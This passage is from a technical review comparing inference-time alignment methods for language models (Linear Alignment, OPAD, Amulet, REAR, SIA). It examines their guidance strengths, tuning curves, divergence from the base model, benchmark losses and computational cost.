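OPAD's lead over Linear Alignment is 16 points on Vicuna-7B, 6.5 on Vicuna-13B, 3.5 on Vicuna-33B and at most 6 on the Llama 3 models. With 400 prompts, chance could explain any of these leads except the one on Vicuna-7B and a similar one on Pythia. Modified Self-CD, which subtracts probabilities instead of logits, does better than Linear Alignment on Vicuna-7B and slightly better on the two smallest Llama models. Subtracting logits therefore has no consistent advantage, at least for roles.

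OPAD's guidance strength for these tasks is only 1.5. If Linear Alignment adds the raw contrast, the result on Vicuna-7B suggests that a gentler update works better, while Amulet's results on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a stronger one does. Both can be true because the models, preferences and judges differ. A ranking of these methods therefore partly reflects their default guidance strengths.

### REAR: scoring whole responses with the same contrast

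A later study, *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested Linear Alignment and Amulet side by side, and its researchers had developed neither method. *REAR* uses the prompt contrast to choose between finished responses instead of changing individual tokens.

They treat a model's behaviour as optimal for some unknown reward. Without the preference, that reward concerns only how well the response answers the question. With it, the reward becomes

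question reward + α · preference reward

where α is the weight that the model itself gives to the preference. REAR, short for realignment reward, replaces α with a larger weight. Nobody can measure α, but only the ratio of the new weight to the old one, λ, affects the ranking of responses. After dropping terms that are the same for every response, the score of a response y is

score(y) = log π₀(y) + λ · [ log π_c(y) − log π₀(y) ]

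Here π_c(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of the whole response with and without the preference in the input. This is the formula for prompt guidance, with λ as the guidance strength.

The decomposition always exists, because the proof defines the preference reward as whatever separates the two runs. Its existence is therefore not independent evidence that this reward matches what the user wants.

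Suppose a user who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics. One candidate response proposes a system of points and badges. Its log-probability is −40 without the preference and −44 with it. Another proposes a study group, with a log-probability of −46 without the preference and −45 with it. At λ = 1, the scores are just the log-probabilities with the preference, so the badges response ranks higher, at −44 against −45. At λ = 20, the study group ranks higher, at −26 against −120.

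The strength of 20 is used only to rank candidates that the prompted model has already written. It would probably ruin the text if it applied to every token. By the standard bound for best-of-N, choosing one of 16 candidates keeps the output distribution within 1.8 nats of the prompted distribution, whatever λ is. Scoring whole responses also avoids the error that guidance introduces by renormalising the distribution at every token.

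Zhang and colleagues use the score in two ways:

- Best-of-16 samples its responses with the preference in the input. One additional pass over each response supplies its probability without the preference.
- Tree search extends several partial responses one line at a time, scores the possible continuations, and keeps the best while preserving some variety. The search uses roughly the same computation as best-of-16.

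They compared both with greedy decoding, Linear Alignment and Amulet on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In another baseline, best-of-16 with self-judging, the model judged whether each of its own responses was good.

Three of the five measures come from PrefEval, which tests whether a model follows preferences from earlier in a conversation. In two of these, the model writes an answer that should follow a preference the user has either stated or only implied. In the third, it chooses among given answers. Multifaceted Bench scores written answers against criteria made for each prompt, and Ping-Pong tests role-play over several turns.

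| Test | Greedy | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Self-judged best-of-16 | REAR best-of-16 | REAR tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, stated preference, written | 67.0 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, implied preference, written | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| PrefEval, implied preference, choice | 71.5 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
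| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

In the paper's average, Linear Alignment improves on greedy decoding by 2.1% and Amulet by 0.7%, compared with 8.4% and 11.6% for the two REAR methods.

The same contrast can therefore be much more useful for selecting responses than for steering tokens. Sampling 16 responses does not fully explain the difference, since self-judging also selected from 16 and gained much less. REAR's best-of-16 also beat selection by a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks, but it requires many times the computation of a single-step update.

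REAR had some advantage in tuning. Its stated default is λ = 20, but its Ping-Pong scores in the table match the best values in the paper's sweep, which were at λ = 50 for best-of-16 and λ = 1 for the tree search. At λ = 1 the search doesn't amplify the preference at all. Linear Alignment and Amulet ran at the default settings of Amulet's code. Tuning can't account for the main result, though, because best-of-16 scored between 71.4 and 74.1 for stated preferences at every λ tested, above both token-level methods.

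Scores fell in longer conversations. With five unrelated turns between the stated preference and the question, greedy decoding's score dropped from 67.0 to 13.3 and the tree search's from 77.7 to 33.4. After 100 turns, they scored 4.0 and 7.2. Linear Alignment and Amulet ran out of memory on these longer inputs, so their scores are unknown. Amplifying a preference seems unlikely to help once the model has nearly stopped responding to it.

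### Why Linear Alignment overtook Amulet

The format of one test accounts for most of the reversal. Linear Alignment leads Amulet by 7.6 points when the model chooses between answers, but trails it by 4.3 points on written answers to stated preferences. Without the choice test, Amulet's average is 1.7% above greedy decoding and Linear Alignment's is 1.1% below. Amulet therefore mostly keeps its lead on written answers, although Linear Alignment is slightly ahead on Multifaceted Bench and Ping-Pong.

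Linear Alignment did well on the choice test, which agrees with the results of Gao and colleagues, who also used multiple choice. If amplification helps on such tests by reducing the model's bias towards certain options, Amulet should benefit too, but it scored below greedy decoding. Amulet ran for 60 iterations here, which corresponds to a guidance strength of about 5.6. That might be high enough to push the model towards tokens that aren't valid choices, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

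The model probably matters as well. Qwen2.5-7B is the successor to Qwen2-7B, on which Amulet had almost no advantage even in its developers' own tests. The REAR paper repeats part of its work using Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which Amulet had done best, but leaves out both token-level methods.

The tests also measure different kinds of preference. A preference for creative or concise writing affects nearly every token, so a small push at each one adds up to a visible change. A dislike of games mainly affects what the response recommends. Pushing later tokens towards the preference can't undo a bad recommendation, but choosing between finished responses can avoid one. This would explain why token-level methods did well on styles and roles but gained little on PrefEval.

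A real user's preferences may also vary by topic. For example, someone may want short answers about recipes and thorough ones about medical questions. Amulet's test applies one style to every question, and the dataset of Gao and colleagues supplies a new description with each question. Neither tests whether a method can tell which of a person's preferences apply to a given question.

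## Step size, divergence, lost capability and cost

Most of the win rates and preference scores so far come from running each method at a single setting. A setting mainly controls the guidance strength, w. Linear Alignment, OPAD and Amulet each vary w through a different parameter, so their tuning curves can be compared only after they are converted to w.

### Tuning curves on one scale

Gao and colleagues varied Linear Alignment's step size from 0 to 8 on their multiple-choice test of personal preferences, using Mistral-7B. Accuracy rises from about two-thirds at 0 to about 77% near 3, then stays roughly level. They take the plateau as a sign of stability, but the test format could also produce it. Once the contrast alone determines which answer the model chooses, a larger step can't change that answer.

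Zhu and colleagues tested OPAD at three values of β on tasks that assign the model a role. OPAD won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% at β = 2, won 57.0% and lost 18.8% at β = 1, and won 39.0% and lost 48.8% at β = 0.5. They don't name the opponent for these comparisons, but it was probably the role prompt alone, because the β = 2 result nearly matches OPAD's result against that prompt on Vicuna-7B (56.0% and 7.5%). If so, the strongest setting, β = 0.5, gave worse answers than ordinary prompting.

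Zhang and colleagues ran their method, Amulet, with 0 to 100 iterations per token. Scores rose most over the first 20 iterations and peaked between 40 and 80 in most runs. Further iterations made the results worse.

The table uses the conversions worked out earlier. The values for Linear Alignment assume the method adds the raw contrast to the prompted logits. If the code normalises the contrast first, the method's steps do not correspond to fixed values of w.

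| Method and test | Setting | Guidance strength w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Alignment, multiple choice | Step 0 | 1 | About 66% correct |
| Linear Alignment, multiple choice | Step 3 | 4 | About 77% correct |
| Linear Alignment, multiple choice | Step 8 | 9 | Close to step 3 |
| OPAD, roles | β = 2 | 1.5 | 48 points ahead |
| OPAD, roles | β = 1 | 2 | 38 points ahead |
| OPAD, roles | β = 0.5 | 3 | 10 points behind |
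| Amulet, writing styles | 20 iterations | 4.5 | Most of the gain |
| Amulet, writing styles | 40 to 80 iterations | 5.2 to 5.9 | Best in most runs |
| Amulet, writing styles | 100 iterations | 6.1 | Lower |

Strength alone doesn't easily explain Amulet's decline, because going from 80 to 100 iterations adds only about 0.2 to w. Either some of the decline is noise, or scores fall steeply just past the peak.

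Amulet's other tuning curves fit the conversion better. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores peaked when α, the weight on the contrast, was 2, and also when λ, the weight on the KL penalty, was 2. If each parameter was varied with the other held at 2, and Amulet ran for 60 iterations, both peaks correspond to a strength of about 5.6. The strength rises with α, from about 2 at α = 1 to more than 100 at α = 4. It falls as λ increases, from more than 100 at λ = 1 to about 2 at λ = 4.

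OPAD was already failing at w = 3, where Amulet was still improving. Differences between their principles probably explain some of this. OPAD's role descriptions are several sentences long and include the instruction "Remember you are not an AI model anymore", while each of Amulet's preferences specifies one style, such as concise writing. A prompt that changes the output more produces a larger contrast, so the same w moves the model further. Zhu and colleagues' plots show this, with a wider spread of log-ratios for roles than for general helpfulness at the same β. A strength tuned on one principle may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same model.

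### Whether the best steps are small

The linear approximation behind Linear Alignment holds only for small steps. In the mathematicians example, the contrasts for "Some", "Wow" and "Here" are −0.2, 0.4 and 0. At this mild level, the local formula for KL divergence stays within about 20% of the exact value up to w = 6, but gives twice the exact value at w = 9.

The linear approximation of the reward is less accurate. If choosing "Wow" earns a reward of 1 and any other choice earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of "Wow". At w = 4, the approximation predicts 0.67, but the actual probability is 0.76. At w = 9, which corresponds to the largest step that Gao and colleagues tested, it predicts 1.20, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

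The local theory does not hold for a strong principle at any strength in the table. Suppose a principle raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. Ordinary prompting already produces a divergence of 1.6 nats at that token, while the local formula gives 0.10. At w = 1.5, OPAD's weakest setting, the exact divergence is 3.9 nats and the local formula gives 0.24.

The update doesn't depend on the local approximation, and in a consistent probability model, stronger guidance should keep making the text fit the principle better. OPAD's result at w = 3 conflicts with this. OPAD was amplifying fit to the role, and it lost on a test whose printed instructions tell the judge to choose the answer that fits the role better. The most likely explanation is that the guided text had become unlike what the model usually writes, so the model's probabilities no longer reflected how well a token fitted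 the role.

### How far the text moves from the base model

None of these settings enforces a limit on divergence from the base model. Gao and colleagues say they estimate the divergence afterwards, but their tables of win rates and accuracies list no KL values.

Zhu and colleagues plotted the KL divergence from the original Mistral model at each token for OPAD and a PPO-trained model. The PPO model stays close to Mistral at most positions, while OPAD diverges much more, especially early in the response. Zhu and colleagues present this larger shift as a sign that OPAD corrects failures that PPO does not.

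The plot shows only that OPAD changes the distributions more than PPO does. This is unsurprising, because PPO's objective penalises divergence from the original model while OPAD's rewards it. The plot has no curve for the prompted model, so readers can't tell how much of the change comes from the prompt and how much from amplifying it. On Mistral dialogue, OPAD led PPO by only 6 points, which is a small gain if the extra divergence carries any risk.

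The main comparisons between Linear Alignment, OPAD and Amulet hold neither w nor KL equal. A comparison at equal KL would show which method gets more out of the same amount of change, and it would take little extra computation:

1. Generate answers to a common set of prompts with each method, at several strengths.
2. At every token, compute the exact KL divergence between the updated and unprompted distributions, which the software already has.
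3. Add up the divergences over each answer and average over the prompts.
4. Compare the methods' quality at strengths where these averages match.

The same calculation could enforce the limit that the theory assumes. At each token, the software would use the chosen w unless the divergence exceeded κ, in which case it would lower w until the divergence equaled κ. With κ = 0.16 nats, the mathematicians example allows a w of up to 2. For the token whose probability a strong principle raises from 0.01 to 0.5, the same limit allows a w of only 0.54, or about half of the prompt's ordinary effect on that token's logit. A limit that seems moderate could therefore block the changes that a strong principle is meant to produce.

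### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Divergence also falls if the software leaves most tokens alone. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, do this with a method they call Sparse Inference-time Alignment, or SIA. At each token it computes the entropy of the base distribution:

H = −Σ π₀(i) · log π₀(i)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a trained value network scores the ten most probable tokens, and the software tilts their probabilities towards the higher scores. Otherwise it samples from the base model.

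The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 across models and tasks. In the plant example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, so SIA would not steer that token. It would steer the token if all three options were equally likely, because the entropy would then be 1.10.

Hu and colleagues compared entropy with other ways of choosing which tokens to steer. Choosing them at random did worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from steering fewer tokens. Steering only the first tokens of a response worked fairly well for safety when few tokens were steered, but poorly for helpfulness. Rules based on the network's attention, which measures how much each token draws on earlier ones, were less consistent.

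When SIA used entropy to choose which tokens to steer, nearly every model scored best with between 20% and 80% of tokens steered. Steering all of them brought no further gain and sometimes lowered the score. Steering about 20% was usually enough to match best-of-8. With SIA steering 20% to 40% of tokens, the Qwen3 models without preference training matched the official chat versions on most benchmarks and sometimes beat them. Llama 3 models caught up only on safety. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in helpfulness and honesty to the base models' lack of fluency.

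Two details of the set-up favour SIA. First, best-of-8 sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each position, while SIA sampled from the top 10. The wider choice gives best-of-N more variety but also lets in more weak tokens. Second, the reward model that scored the results, which Hu and colleagues describe as independent, belongs to the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may share errors. They also used GPT-4o as a judge in some settings, and they report the same relative trends.

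Hu and colleagues train the value network by requiring only that the average of its predictions over a response match the response's reward. Controlled decoding instead trains the network to predict the final reward from every prefix. Over many responses this older loss leads to the true value, although Hu and colleagues argue that it misrepresents a value function because it gives every prefix of a response the same target. Their loss does not determine the value of any single prefix, since raising one prediction and lowering another can leave the average unchanged.

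In practice the new loss still worked better. With every token steered, the safety score of Qwen3-1.7B rose from −6.5 to 13.0 with the older loss and to 16.3 with the new one. Hu and colleagues also inserted a nonsense phrase into the middle of responses. The network trained with the new loss gave the phrase a clearly lower score, while the scores from the network trained with the older loss hardly changed in response to errors after the opening words.

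Stronger guidance also did less harm when steering was sparse. When SIA steered every token, raising the weight on the value network sometimes made answers much worse, as it did for two Qwen3 models on general instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a noisy score does more harm than good where the model would already continue well without it.

A raw prompt contrast has less to gain from this than a noisy value network, because the contrast is already close to zero where the principle doesn't matter, while the network gives each candidate a somewhat different score at every position. A normalised contrast could gain much more than a raw one, because its step is equally long everywhere.

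### Lost capability

If guidance pushes a correct answer below a wrong one, scores on ordinary tests should fall. Gao and colleagues ran eleven such tests with the principle for helpfulness and harmlessness switched on. The table shows the scores on six of them, as percentages. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about school and university subjects, and GSM8K of arithmetic word problems. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP contain questions about a given passage, Natural Questions contains factual questions with no passage, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. LA stands for Linear Alignment.

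| Test | Vicuna | LA | DPO | PPO | Mistral | LA | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| GSM8K | 24.1 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 43.4 | 42.8 | 43.7 | 43.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 22.8 | 17.5 | 22.2 | 19.4 | 51.1 | 41.7 | 36.8 | 43.7 |
| DROP | 31.3 | 33.4 | 31.5 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 19.9 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
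| HumanEval | 7.3 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 26.8 | 30.5 |

Linear Alignment raises Vicuna's average over all eleven tests by about half a point and lowers Mistral's by 1.5 points. Most of Mistral's loss comes from SQuAD 2.0, but eight other scores also fall, each by 0.5 to 3 points.

In Gao and colleagues' table, no score on the tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers changes by more than 1.7 points. All the large changes, both increases and decreases, are on tests with written answers. This contradicts their claim that the main changes occur on the fixed-answer tests and that tests with written answers avoid the problem.

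The drop on SQuAD 2.0 may reflect answer style more than reading ability. Short answers that match a reference score best on the test, while the principle is an instruction to add background information. DPO and PPO also lower Mistral's score, by 14 and 7 points, which fits the idea that any training towards fuller, chattier answers hurts on this test. The table doesn't include a run with the principle in the prompt but no amplification, which would show how much of the loss comes from the principle's wording.

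The HumanEval percentages are out of 164 problems. The number solved rises from 12 to 24 for Vicuna and falls from 46 to 41 for Mistral. A loss of five problems could easily be chance. Vicuna's gain is harder to attribute to chance, but it isn't obvious why a principle about helpfulness would improve programming, and Mistral did not improve. PPO lowered Vicuna's DROP score by 13 points, so changing the weights can do more damage than changing the logits.

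Zhu and colleagues checked fluency by measuring perplexity, which is low when another model, here GPT-2, predicts the text well. On Mistral dialogue, OPAD scored 12.5 and Linear Alignment 13.1, compared with 14.9 for the unprompted model. Their modified version of Self-CD scored 27.0. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, hardly changed with OPAD or Linear Alignment.

Low perplexity isn't always good, because repetitive text is very easy to predict. In one printed example, a user asks whether Irish people are alcoholics, and the Linear Alignment answer repeats one long sentence about people who struggle with addiction until the text ends. The averages don't suggest that this happens often. But all the answers came from greedy decoding, so the test can't show whether guidance makes repeated answers to the same question more alike.

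### Speed and memory

The two published speed measurements seem to conflict. Both used A800 GPUs and the same two models. The OPAD speeds were converted from seconds per token.

| Method and model | Tokens per second, before | After | Memory before (MB) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Alignment, Vicuna | 46.0 | 42.4 | 14,129 | 15,347 |
| Linear Alignment, Mistral | 44.9 | 42.5 | 15,306 | 15,553 |
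| OPAD, Vicuna | 27.1 | 13.7 | 13,961 | 13,824 |
| OPAD, Mistral | 26.6 | 13.6 | 14,611 | 14,585 |

Linear Alignment slows generation by 5% to 8%, while OPAD halves its speed. Yet both methods run the model twice per token and then do arithmetic on the logits that takes almost no time.

The difference is in how the two passes run. Gao and colleagues process both contexts in one batch. When a GPU serves a single user, it spends much of each step loading the model's weights and starting operations, and a second context in the same batch shares most of that work. Zhu and colleagues report two forward passes per token and twice the time, as would be expected if the passes ran one after the other. OPAD could presumably use the same batching, since it needs the same two sets of logits.

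Each figure is therefore right for its own set-up, but not for the method in general. For one user on one GPU, the delay can be small. A provider that already fills its batches with requests from many users has less spare capacity, so the second context could come closer to doubling the cost.

The second context also needs its own cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. This cache added about 1,200 MB for Vicuna but 250 MB for Mistral, whose design stores a quarter as much per token. OPAD's memory use appears to fall slightly, but the reduction is unlikely to be real.

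### Compared with best-of-N and training

Best-of-16 can also run as a batch, so the user doesn't necessarily wait 16 times as long, but it still takes about eight times as much total computation as a prompt contrast.

SIA falls in between. With ten candidates per token and a value network as large as the model, steering every token takes about ten times the computation of ordinary generation. Steering a fifth of the tokens should therefore take about three times the computation of ordinary generation, which is more than a prompt contrast takes. SIA also needs memory for the value network, which must be trained first, although this took only a few hours on one GPU. Hu and colleagues report that combining SIA with best-of-N reached the same quality as best-of-N alone with 3 to 6 times fewer passes.

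Fine-tuning adds computation only during training. PPO keeps four models in use while it trains, but the finished model runs at its normal speed, whereas a prompt contrast requires a second pass for every token generated.

A rough calculation shows when training takes less computation than a prompt contrast. Suppose DPO goes once through the 161,000 pairs that Gao and colleagues used, with 300 tokens per response, or about 97 million tokens in total. Training on one token takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and the comparison with the base model adds a fourth, for a total of about 390 million passes. A prompt contrast adds one pass for each generated token, so it reaches the same total after about 1.3 million answers of 300 tokens. A popular service could generate that many in days, but one person who wants shorter answers would never request that many. The computational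 argument for these methods is therefore much stronger for personal preferences than for general ones.

### Access to logits

To apply a prompt contrast, the software needs the logits of both runs at every token and has to change them before the model samples. An interface that returns only finished text can't support this. One that returns the probabilities of a few top tokens would allow a partial version, limited to tokens that are among the top few in both runs. This version could require two requests for every token of the answer.

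The owner of a closed model has the access the method needs and could offer guidance strength as a setting. Users can't add this setting themselves, but they can write the principle into the prompt, or request several answers and choose the best with their own reward model.
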